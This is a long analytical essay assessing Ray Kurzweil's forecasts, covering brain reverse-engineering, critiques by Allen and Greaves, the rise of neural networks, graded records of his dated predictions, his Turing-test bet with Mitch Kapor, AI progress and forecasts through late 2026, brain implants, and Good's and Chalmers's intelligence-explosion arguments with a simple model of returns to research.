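The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker told IEEE Spectrum in 2008 that "sheer processing power is not a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems." Kurzweil had already conceded this in 2001, when he wrote that hardware was a "necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level ability and that the machine's organisation and content, which he called the software of intelligence, also mattered.

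A computer can far exceed Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power without matching human intelligence. According to *The Singularity is Nearer*, a Google cloud system could perform about 2.6 × 10^19 operations per second by 2023. That is 1,300 times his 2001 estimate for the brain, but the system could not reliably do the work of one person.

Pinker and Kurzweil therefore disagree about software, not about whether a machine needs it. Kurzweil thought it would arrive roughly on schedule, because the tools for finding it would improve exponentially too. He described two ways to get it. One was to train large neural networks, combined with other methods, until they understood language. He expected computers to read with understanding by the 2010s, after which people could have them read all the world's literature. But he thought the "most compelling scenario" was to reverse-engineer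 the brain, in three stages:

1. *Scan it.* Researchers slice a frozen brain thinly and record every neuron and connection, or scan a living one from outside the skull. By about 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells can scan it from inside the capillaries.
2. *Find the principles.* Researchers work out what each region computes. They need not copy every connection, because each region repeats the same patterns many times.
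3. *Build a machine on those principles.* Engineers design neural networks that work in a similar way, train them, and run them on circuits that are millions of times faster than neurons.

Kurzweil's best example of the second stage was Lloyd Watts's model of part of the human auditory system. Watts used studies of specific neuron types and their connections to write software with five parallel pathways. It ran in real time and could locate and identify sounds with many of the properties of human hearing. The model was a success, but researchers can play a sound and check how the auditory system responds. They have no equally clear test for the parts of the brain that plan a holiday or follow an argument.

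Kurzweil considered the robots the most practical way to capture every important detail, but he expected them about a year after machines matched humans in 2029. The 2029 date therefore depended on cruder scans being good enough. He still supported reverse-engineering the brain in *How to Create a Mind* (2012), writing that people might regard it as "the most important project in the universe". *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind* (2012), a review of the book, agreed with him about the project's importance but not about the theory he built on it.

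### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published the best-known attack on this step, "The Singularity Isn't Near", in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs software, which people could get by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating it, or creating something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought all three unlikely by 2045.

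Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As scientists study a natural system more deeply, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories, so each advance is harder than the last. In a passage reprinted in the economist Arnold Kling's *The Complexity Brake*, they contrasted a computer's billions of identical transistors with the brain, where they said evolution has shaped every structure for a particular job. They also said that understanding the brain's neural structure was "getting harder as we learn more", in a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011).

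Suppose the effort that goes into brain science, including computing, doubles every year. If each advance takes the same effort, the number of advances per year also doubles, as Kurzweil expects. If each advance takes twice the effort of the one before, researchers keep making about one advance a year. Allen and Greaves could therefore accept that tools improve exponentially, but they needed to show that the difficulty rises as fast, and they offered no measurements of it. AI Impacts similarly objects that a qualitative claim that progress is slow and much remains to be done cannot show that people will fail to reach the goal by a particular year.

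Allen and Greaves made a stronger argument about duplication. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats their analogy that a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy is not enough to simulate its flight, because a programmer must also know how the parts work together. Cannon (2011) replied in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people model systems they do not understand. But someone still has to know which features to scan and how each part behaves.

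Research on the roundworm *C. elegans* supports Allen and Greaves's argument. Researchers published a wiring diagram of its 302 neurons in 1986, and decades later they still could not derive the worm's full behaviour from it. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but not how strong each connection is or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron.

### How much design is in the genome?

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen had cited only the 2001 essay and had apparently not read *The Singularity Is Near*. To show how fast software can improve, he cited a production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve with the computers and methods of 1988 but took about one minute in 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. This refutes the idea that software always lags behind hardware. But programmers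 know exactly what they are trying to speed up in such planning problems because the problems have a precise mathematical definition, and nobody has such a definition of general intelligence.

Kurzweil's main reply was to the claim that evolution shaped every structure in the brain for a particular job. He said this was impossible if it meant that each circuit had its own design, because the genome is too small to hold so many designs. The human genome has about three billion letters, or roughly 800 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) quotes Kurzweil's estimate that it would compress to about 50 million bytes.

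Naming one of the brain's 10^11 neurons takes about 37 bits, or a little under five bytes. A list of where all 10^14 connections lead would fill nearly 5 × 10^14 bytes, about nine million times the size of the compressed genome. The genome is too small to hold such a list, so it must contain rules for growing the connections. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, a reply to the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, Kurzweil explained that the wiring starts out partly random and organises itself as a person encounters the world. In a letter to *Commentary*, he gave the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that contains more than half of its neurons, as an example of a simple design repeated many times.

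This argument drew criticism as early as 2010. In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*, the biologist PZ Myers (2010) objected that the genome is only a starting point, and that later interactions add more and more information. The neurologist Steven Novella made a similar point on Skepticblog. Kurzweil largely agrees, since he wrote in 2001 that contact with the world makes the brain more than ten million times as complex as its initial design. He also said he had never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from its genome. He meant only to rebut the claim that an equivalent machine would need trillions of lines of code.

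The argument shows that a fairly short set of instructions, the genome, can produce a human mind when combined with a body and an upbringing, but it does not show that people can find such instructions quickly. The secret key to a strong modern cipher, for example, is only 32 bytes long, yet nobody can find it by searching. The genome's instructions are also written for living cells, so anyone who wants to run them on a computer must first work out what the cells do with them.

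### Learning without understanding

Allen and Greaves were broadly right about one way of building AI from scratch, writing the rules by hand. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil calls the same problem the "complexity ceiling". MYCIN, a medical program of the 1970s, chose treatments for infections with rules such as "if the infection is fungal meningitis and the patient has been to certain regions, then...". In a 1979 evaluation it did at least as well as the doctors. But rules interact. Ten rules can combine in 1,023 ways and a hundred in more than 10^30, so eventually each correction causes more than one new error. Programmers on the Cyc project have entered common-sense knowledge by hand since 1984 and face the same ceiling.

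Neural networks avoid this difficulty because, in Kurzweil's words, they "solve problems without understanding them". A network starts with connection strengths that are usually random. A training program feeds it an example, compares its output with the right answer and adjusts the strengths slightly to reduce the error. After enough examples, the network gives good answers to new questions. Its designers have to understand the training procedure, but they do not have to write rules for solving the problem or understand how a person would solve it.

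Neural networks with many layers were proposed decades before they succeeded. In 1964, Kurzweil visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell University and saw the Perceptron, a network with one layer of artificial neurons that recognised printed letters but failed when their size or font changed. Rosenblatt told him that more layers would fix this. In 1969, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a single layer cannot compute some simple functions, such as "one of these two inputs is on, but not both", and most of the funding stopped. Rosenblatt died in 1971 without testing his idea. Researchers were commonly using several layers about a decade later, but deep networks needed more computing power and data than anyone had until the 2010s. By Kurzweil's figures, the amount of computing power a dollar could buy grew about 2.8 billion times between 1969 and 2016.

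Large language models extend the same method to text. The training program repeatedly runs the network to predict the next piece of a document and adjusts billions of connection strengths when the prediction is wrong. By the time Kurzweil finished his 2024 book, such models could write essays, pass bar exams and turn plain instructions into working code. Their designers did not have a detailed model of the brain. The artificial neuron is a crude simplification of a biological one, and Kurzweil himself notes that people devised the method before they knew in detail how biological networks are organised.

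This history shows that Kurzweil was right to emphasize computation and learning. Rosenblatt had the right idea half a century too early, and cheaper computing was a large part of what he lacked. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's computing power would also have given a surprisingly close guess of how much training broad ability would take. At his figure of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second, a brain performs about 1.9 × 10^25 in thirty years. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, the first model with really broad abilities. The match is partly luck, because the brain figure is so uncertain, and GPT-4 was well short of a thirty-year-old at most kinds of work.

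His genome argument also looks better than it did in 2011. A compact design can grow into something very complicated by learning, as he said of the brain, and language models are an example. The instructions that define and train one are short compared with the result. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion connection strengths, which take up about 350 billion bytes at two bytes each, and no programmer chose any of them individually.

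Brain scanning, Kurzweil's preferred route to human-level intelligence, has contributed very little. In 2001, he expected complete maps of all the relevant features of the human brain by the 2020s. In 2024, researchers at Google and Harvard published a detailed map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex, which took up 1.4 million gigabytes. A whole brain is more than a million times larger. Kurzweil had also mentioned the route that worked, having computers read large amounts of text, but he had the order wrong. He thought computers would learn to understand language before reading the world's literature, whereas language models learned language by reading.

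Allen and Greaves were also only partly right. Neuroscience is still hard, and a detailed understanding of the brain still looks distant. But they wrongly assumed that the complexity brake would slow every attempt to build intelligence from scratch. It slowed people who were trying to understand intelligence, but training a network requires much less understanding than writing its rules. People do not fully understand the resulting networks either, so part of the difficulty has moved from building the machine to explaining how it works.

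### Is text enough?

It is still unclear whether the method that produced language models can reach human-level intelligence. Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on deep neural networks, but he argues that large language models alone will not reach that level. He wants machines to learn how the physical world behaves, largely from video and other sensory data.

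In one argument from 2024, LeCun compared how much data a child takes in through the eyes with how much text a large language model learns from. By the age of four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. The optic nerves have about two million fibres, and he assumes each carries about ten bytes a second, for a total of roughly 10^15 bytes. A model of the time learned from about 2 × 10^13 bytes of text, about fifty times less. The weakness of the comparison is that most of what a child sees is almost the same as a moment earlier, while text is much denser. Children blind from birth also grow up with normal human intelligence, although LeCun can answer that they learn about the world through touch and hearing.

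A better reply is that language models can already do many different kinds of task. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil took the widening abilities of GPT-4 and Google's Gemini as an encouraging sign of progress towards general intelligence. But most of those tasks involve words, code or images, so success at them does not directly test LeCun's claim about the physical world.

Kurzweil would add that such doubts have often been wrong. His example is Tomaso Poggio, an expert on AI and the brain at MIT, who said in October 2014 that a machine able to describe the content of an image would require another cycle of basic research and was at least two decades away. The following month, Google presented a system that could do it. Poggio's mistake is a good reason to distrust confident statements about what machines cannot do, but it does not show that LeCun is wrong.

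If LeCun is right, people will still build human-level machines out of neural networks and a lot of computing, as Kurzweil expects, but they will first have to find another way to train the networks. The price of computing does not determine how long that search would take.

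## How have Kurzweil's dates held up?

Kurzweil has published dated predictions since the 1980s, and enough of the dates have passed to judge his record. In his best-known early success, he predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and Deep Blue did it in 1997. The largest test of his record is *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099 in hundreds of short statements that others can grade.

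### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

In *How My Predictions Are Faring*, Kurzweil (2010) counted 147 predictions for 2009 in the book. He marked 115 of them entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. The first two groups total 127, or 86 per cent. He gave the same figure to Fortune (2017) and named self-driving cars by 2009 as a miss. Dan Luu, who has reviewed the records of several futurists, quotes the figure from Peter Diamandis, who founded Singularity University with Kurzweil.

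"Essentially correct" meant that a prediction had not come true by the end of 2009 but that Kurzweil expected it to within a year or two. For example, he had predicted that a top supercomputer would perform 20 million billion calculations per second by 2009, and in 2010 IBM was building one that fast for 2012. He argued that he had dated his predictions only by decade. He also said his critics had claimed such things were decades or centuries away, or would never happen, and had never accused him of being three years early.

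That is a fair reply to anyone who thought the machine impossible. It is less convincing from Kurzweil, who took up forecasting to bring his inventions to market at the right moment and told Fortune that "timing is important to everything". But the near misses account for only 8 of the 86 percentage points in his own score. Most of his disagreement with other graders concerns predictions he marked as entirely correct.

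Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, organised the best-known independent grading of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009. In *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013), he divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to mark these as true, weakly true, impossible to decide, weakly false or false. One volunteer graded every statement, but giving each volunteer equal weight made little difference to the result. A second group, recruited through the volunteering site Youtopia, graded more harshly.

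Armstrong repeated the exercise for the 2019 predictions with 105 statements and 34 assessors, 24 of whom graded every statement. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports that the assessors marked 52 per cent of the statements simply false.

| Year predicted | Graders | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Kurzweil himself | 86% | 12% (his "partly correct") | 2% |
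| 2009 | Armstrong's nine assessors | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia volunteers | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | Armstrong's 34 assessors | 24% | 10% | 67% |

The assessors agreed perfectly on five of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, and marked all five false. These concerned virtual reality or touch at a distance, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images so lifelike that people could not tell whether the other person was in the room. The highest mark went to the prediction that a human underclass would still be an issue, which was a safe guess. The second-highest went to a more impressive one, that people would protect their privacy with nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded practically every move they made.

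### What counts as a portable computer?

Some of these grades depend more on wording than on technology. Kurzweil predicted that most portable computers would not have keyboards by 2009, and he marked this correct. He counted music players, cameras and phones as portable computers, and pointed out that his full sentence mentioned devices that make phone calls and give directions. A grader who took "portable computer" to mean a laptop would mark it false.

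He also predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen networked computers on and around their bodies. He marked this "essentially correct" after imagining someone at a desk with a phone, a camera, an iPod, a headset, a notebook and a printer. He got close to twelve by counting several computers inside some of the devices, and he expected multi-core processors to take the total past a dozen soon. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* objected that a processor with several cores is still one computer.

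Kurzweil's score also depends on how graders divide the text into predictions. He wrote that long-distance travel would use intelligent roads and that most local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong's list treated these as two predictions. One assessor marked the first false and the second true, which gives Kurzweil half marks for a passage whose only bold claim had failed. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, which found his predictions "difficult and contentious" to score, describes an earlier self-assessment in which he counted 108 predictions in the same book. He marked 89 entirely correct and 13 essentially correct, or 94 per cent. Other counts of the book's predictions are 147 and 172.

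Some volunteers may also have graded Kurzweil unfairly because they didn't know about recent products, and readers of a rationalist website had less reason than he did to interpret his predictions generously. His score also has no baseline, because nobody else seems to have written a comparable set of predictions in 1999 for the same people to grade. Armstrong thought even 30 per cent was much better than chance for claims this specific, and called Kurzweil an "acceptable prognosticator" who was very poor at assessing himself. That judgment seems about right for the 2009 predictions, though generous for the 2019 ones.

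Kurzweil's defenders sometimes say that he is right about what will happen but ten years early, which would put human-level AI around 2039. If everything instead takes twice as long as he expected in 1999, it would arrive in 2059. But his errors have not been uniform. A commenter who reviewed the predictions in 2020 thought he had overestimated changes in hardware and biology and done much better on software. Speech recognition, glasses with live captions and translation apps had all become practical only in the preceding few years. If this pattern holds, the 2029 date, which is mainly about software, is more likely to be right than the 2045 date, which requires new hardware inside the body.

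Some predictions also failed because people did not want the technology yet. Kurzweil expected most teaching to be remote by 2019. The assessors marked this false, but it was briefly true in 2020, when the COVID-19 pandemic closed schools.

### The wager with Mitch Kapor

In 2002 Kurzweil made a bet about the 2029 date with Mitch Kapor, the founder of the software company Lotus. They put up $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The Long Now Foundation, which encourages long-term thinking, administers the bet, and the money goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, gives the rules:

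1. Three judges each interview four candidates, a computer and three people, by text message. Each interview lasts two hours, which makes 24 hours of interviews in all.
2. Each judge then decides whether each candidate is human. The computer has to convince at least two of the three judges.
3. Each judge also ranks the four candidates from least to most human. The computer's median rank has to equal or beat the median ranks of at least two of the three people.

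All the candidates may invent their life stories. The people must have no machine enhancement, and the judges must not know them.

The ranking makes the test harder than it looks. Even a computer that imitates a person so well that the judges can only rank the four candidates at random has only a somewhat better than even chance of passing, because it must finish in the top half by luck, with ties counting in its favour. The rules require at least three trials in a session but don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third has to settle such details.

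Kapor (2002), in *Why I Think I Will Win*, argued that to pass the Turing test, a machine would have to communicate by text at least as competently as a person. No machine was close to that in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman made headlines for convincing a third of the judges in five-minute chats that it was human. It posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which excused its gaps in English and general knowledge. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil was unimpressed, posted a transcript to show why, and expected a long period of dubious claims that machines had passed.

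The evidence became much stronger in 2025. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California, San Diego, had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time and then say which was the person. When the researchers instructed OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a particular kind of human character, participants chose it over the real person 73 per cent of the time. Without that instruction, they chose it 36 per cent of the time. They chose ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23 per cent of the time.

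A machine that people choose over a human three times in four has passed a Turing test in any ordinary sense, but not the one in Kurzweil's bet with Kapor. The judges in that test have twenty-four times as long, so they can teach a candidate a new game and see how it learns, or return after an hour to something it said at the start. In September 2025, the Metaculus forecasting page *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) showed 524 forecasters giving Kurzweil an 85 per cent chance of winning.

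Winning the bet would not settle whether the machine was AGI. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes Kurzweil's 2005 prediction that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, "indicating intelligence indistinguishable from that of biological humans". He treats the test as evidence of general human ability, but the Metaculus forecasters seem to separate the test from that ability. They gave AI only a 12 per cent chance of turning $100,000 into a million dollars on a retail website within a few months, before 2030. Most people would fail at that too, but the forecast does show that they think sounding human is much easier than running a successful business.

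The 2029 prediction therefore succeeds fully only if a machine passes under the wager's rules and machines can also do the cognitive work of skilled people, including projects that take months. If a machine passes but cannot do that work, Kurzweil wins the bet, but the inference he drew from the test is wrong. Kapor wins if machines can do the work but give themselves away in conversation, perhaps by knowing too much, although Kurzweil would then be right about the more important question.

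Kurzweil has already allowed for a near miss. In his film *The Singularity is Near*, an AI called Ramona fails the Turing test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win their bet, but says his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct". That would be a reasonable defense, since people once thought passing the test would take centuries.

### How close are machines in late 2026?

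The most useful measure for the second condition comes from METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then finds the length of task at which an AI succeeds half the time. It calls this length the AI's time horizon. According to Harsh Shivam's *AI singularity explained*, the horizon rose from about four minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly twelve hours by early 2026. That is about seven and a half doublings in two years, or one every three months.

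In spring 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it cannot reliably measure longer horizons with its current tasks. If the horizon doubles every four months from there, a little slower than before, it would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the summer of 2028. That would be in time for Kurzweil's date, but the projection depends on seven more doublings that nobody can yet measure. The horizon also describes tasks that a machine fails half the time, and it covers only tasks with a clear measure of success, while most jobs include a good deal of work without one.

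ARC-AGI-3 puts an AI into small games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal by playing. People can solve all of the games. The best model scored about 0.5 per cent when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026. In September the foundation gave two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The scores differed because of the harness, the software that passes information to a model and manages what it keeps in memory. The lower score came from the foundation's standard harness, which it uses to compare models from different companies, and the higher score from one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI.

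The lower score is the fairer comparison between models, and the higher one shows what the model can do with suitable tools, which people also have at work. By either score, a test that every model failed in March was nearly solved by September. The foundation still did not claim that Astra was an AGI, since learning small games quickly is only one part of intelligence.

Results from real work are less impressive. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180 per cent but the number of software releases by only 30 per cent. Someone has to decide what is worth building and whether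 the result is any good, and in benchmarks people have usually made those decisions in advance. In an Anthropic experiment that Shivam describes, people chose a safety problem and wrote the scoring rules. Claude agents closed 97 per cent of a performance gap, against 23 per cent for two human researchers in about a week.

AI has nevertheless done remarkable work outside benchmarks. In July 2026, mathematicians using Anthropic's Fable 5 found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open for decades.

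Forecasts of human-level AI now range from next year to the middle of the century, partly because forecasters define it so differently:

| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A superhuman AI researcher | By 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "weakly general" AI that passes a Turing test, a reading test and a school mathematics exam and learns a video game | August 2028 |
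| Metaculus, September 2025 | AI that passes a long Turing test with expert, adversarial judges | April 2029 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | A "general" AI that also handles images and sound in the test, writes code and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical job | 2050, if it arrives this century |

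The AI Futures Project is a small group that publishes detailed scenarios of AI development. The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026) reports that the group made its predicted dates five months earlier in November, mainly because METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving almost twice as fast on certain tests as a year before. Even sympathetic readers think the group's forecast may be too early. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance that AI can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, although he would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028.

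The expert panel's date is much later, partly because its definition would exclude an AI that outperformed nearly every lawyer, accountant and programmer but lagged in a single office job. The panel also answered in April and May, before Astra and METR's November estimate, and the institute has said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress. The year 2029 was an eccentric date for human-level AI in 1999. It is now towards the early end of a wide range of forecasts, and several well-informed forecasters consider it late.

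### Did the Singularity begin in 2026?

In 2026, several leaders of AI companies said the singularity had arrived or was about to. In January Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted that people had entered it and that "2026 is the year of Singularity," according to Fair Observer's *Singularity and the Doomsday Clock* (2026). In May Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said humanity was in its "foothills". Musk posted "We are in the Singularity" on 22 July, and Altman's podcast interview came out three days later.

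Altman told the podcast that this was the moment he and others used to discuss at lunch "in a very not-serious way", and that he expected it to be hugely positive. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) took him to mean that AI could now improve itself. He had been more careful in a 2025 essay, quoted by Shivam, where he described a "larval version" of recursive self-improvement and distinguished it from an AI that rewrites its own code without human help.

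On 17 October, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark made the most developed case in a lecture to economists and officials at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in Bangkok, saying there was now convincing evidence that the singularity had begun. He wrote more cautiously of its "early stages" in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), the newsletter where he published the speech. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026), he had in mind a process in which AI helps scientists make discoveries, the discoveries improve technology and infrastructure, and these make better AI possible.

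None of the three was describing the singularity that Kurzweil dates to 2045, when only people who have merged with machines can keep up. Altman and Clark were talking about the start of a process, and Musk's short posts did not define the term. Unenhanced people can still follow events in 2026, though only just. For instance, human mathematicians could check the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that Fable 5 helped to find.

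Clark's economic figures also describe a milder future than Kurzweil's. He presented an extreme scenario from Anthropic's economists in which American GDP grows a little over 9 per cent a year, from about $31 trillion to $44 trillion by 2030. That would be astonishing in a rich country, but China's economy grew about that fast for three decades, and people there lived through it without brain implants.

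The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (2026) reports that in May Clark put the chance of AI building its own successors unaided at 30 per cent by 2027 and about 60 per cent by the end of 2028, so he did not mean that AI already does this.

Researchers were mostly sceptical of Altman's remark. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that Altman believed it, since Altman had recently said that AI could be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared the moment to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may not notice crossing the boundary. The comparison is apt, but it undermines such announcements, because if nobody can tell from the inside when the singularity begins, Altman and Clark cannot tell either.

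They also have a commercial interest in AI. Clark acknowledges that he is helping to build the technology he describes, and Anthropic's shares began trading a month after his lecture. His evidence still deserves consideration, but the word "singularity" adds little to it.

### Robots in the bloodstream by 2045

Kurzweil's 2045 date depends on connecting brains closely to computers, and this technology is far behind AI.

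Brain implants do work. Neuralink, a company Musk co-founded, put its first device into a person in January 2024 and had implanted twelve by September 2025. Paralysed people use the device, which has 1,024 electrodes, to move a cursor by thought. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Davis, described a man with motor neurone disease who could speak through a computer. The computer read signals from 256 electrodes in his brain and got up to 97.5 per cent of his words right.

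These results are valuable for people who have lost the ability to move or speak, but healthy people gain nothing from them yet because hands and a voice are still faster. The implants also mostly read signals that the brain would otherwise send to the muscles. Kurzweil's merger requires computers to take part in thinking. They would have to send detailed information into the brain as well as read it out, and nobody knows how to write an idea into the cortex.

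The number of connections has grown slowly as well. The first paralysed person to receive a comparable implant, in 2004, had about 100 electrodes, so the number has grown roughly tenfold in twenty years. The neuroscientists Ian Stevenson and Konrad Kording found in 2011 that the number of neurons researchers could record at once had doubled about every seven years since the 1950s. Kurzweil claimed in 2005 that the resolution of brain-sensing tools was doubling every year. Starting from about 1,000 electrodes in 2024, doubling every seven years would give about 8,000 by 2045, while doubling every year would give about two billion.

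Kurzweil expects to avoid surgery by sending robots through the capillaries, which are between five and ten thousandths of a millimetre wide. In December 2025, engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described what they called the smallest fully programmable autonomous robots. These swim, measure temperature and carry a tiny light-powered computer, but they are about 0.3 millimetres long, about forty times too big. Researchers have also folded strands of DNA into devices small enough for any capillary. In 2018 one team used such devices to deliver a clotting agent to tumours in mice. These devices are more like drugs than robots, because they cannot compute much or send signals to a machine outside the body.

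The scanning robots that Kurzweil expected by about 2030 will almost certainly be late, but size alone does not rule out 2045. If engineers halved the length of the Pennsylvania robots every three years, they would fit through a capillary by about 2041. The robots would still need power inside the skull, where there is no light, and a way to exchange signals with neurons. Billions of them would also have to stay in the brain's smallest blood vessels without causing a stroke.

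His best answer is that AI will do the engineering. If machines match the best scientists by 2029 and keep improving, the sixteen years to 2045 could bring far more medical progress than the last sixteen did. This is plausible for design, but much less so for testing. Neuralink took about eight years from its founding to its first patient, even though other groups had already put electrodes into people. Regulators will want even stronger evidence before they let healthy people have robots put in their brains, and a trial that looks for harm after ten years takes ten years, however intelligent its designers are. Faster simulations might replace some of these trials, but only once doctors had good reason to trust them. If AI keeps improving in the meantime, 2045 may be closer to the future Vinge feared than to the one Kurzweil promised, with people living alongside far more capable machines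 without having merged with them.

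## Would AI that improves AI cause an intelligence explosion?

Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 has its best chance of coming true if AI does the engineering, which means AI has to help build better AI. I. J. Good expected this loop to cause an intelligence explosion, whereas Kurzweil treats it as part of a smooth curve. Which of them is right depends on how much each improvement helps researchers find the next one.

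### Good's argument, step by step

Good's argument takes up only a few sentences. In numbered steps, it runs:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at designing machines, as at every other intellectual activity.
2. People designed the machine, so it can design one better than itself.
3. Every later machine can do the same, so machine intelligence explodes and leaves human intelligence far behind.

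The last step of the argument is the weak one. A machine that designs better than people can presumably improve on a human design once, but the argument doesn't establish how large each improvement would be. If each is much smaller than the one before, progress levels off. Yudkowsky later restated the problem in economic terms, as a question about the returns on reinvesting intelligence to produce more of it.

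In an earlier version of the argument, Good (1962) assumed that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could build one with that of a baby at many times the expense. Spending a small percentage more would then produce "the baby Newton and better". People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Language models have not become cheaper to improve in this way. Over a wide range, multiplying the computing power used in training by a fixed factor has produced roughly the same gain each time.

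The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, put Good's argument into a more careful form. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. His argument is:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
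3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. There will therefore be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also applies only if no war, shortage of resources, decision not to continue or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

Chalmers supports the second premise by arguing that people will probably build AI by a method they can extend. Machine learning is such a method, since researchers can improve the learning procedure or run it for longer. Large language models, which did not exist when he wrote this, fit his description well. Brain emulation may not qualify, because copying a brain more accurately does not make it cleverer.

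The argument depends mainly on its third premise, which in turn relies on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis: a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then 2.5 and so on, intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above the starting point. Chalmers thought the thesis was perhaps the most promising place to attack the argument. A journal later published comments on his paper by 27 authors, and he was mildly disappointed that none of them had concentrated on the thesis.

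His own defence of the thesis is that small differences in ability can have large effects. The gap between Alan Turing and an average person is small on the scale that runs from mice to superintelligence, yet Turing helped to invent the computer, while most people invent nothing of importance. The example gives the thesis some support, because it shows that talent matters a great deal at the frontier of a subject. But Turing designed a calculating machine rather than a more intelligent person, and his success does not show that the next frontier will be equally easy to reach.

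### How long would each doubling take?

Even if the proportionality thesis is true, an intelligence explosion may not follow, because the improvements also have to come quickly. Economists therefore ask how long each one would take.

Let C be AI capability, measured by how much research AI can do on a fixed stock of chips, and let I be all the research input so far. The returns to research, r, are the number of times C doubles for each doubling of I. In suitable units:

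C = I^r

If AI does all the research, input accumulates in proportion to capability:

dI/dt = kC

To double C, the total input has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new input as the one before. Meanwhile, AI has become twice as productive. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

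| r | First four doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |

When r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last and progress fizzles out. When r is 1, AI keeps improving exponentially at the old rate. When r is 2, each doubling takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before, and the intervals add up to a finite total:

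12 ÷ (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41 months

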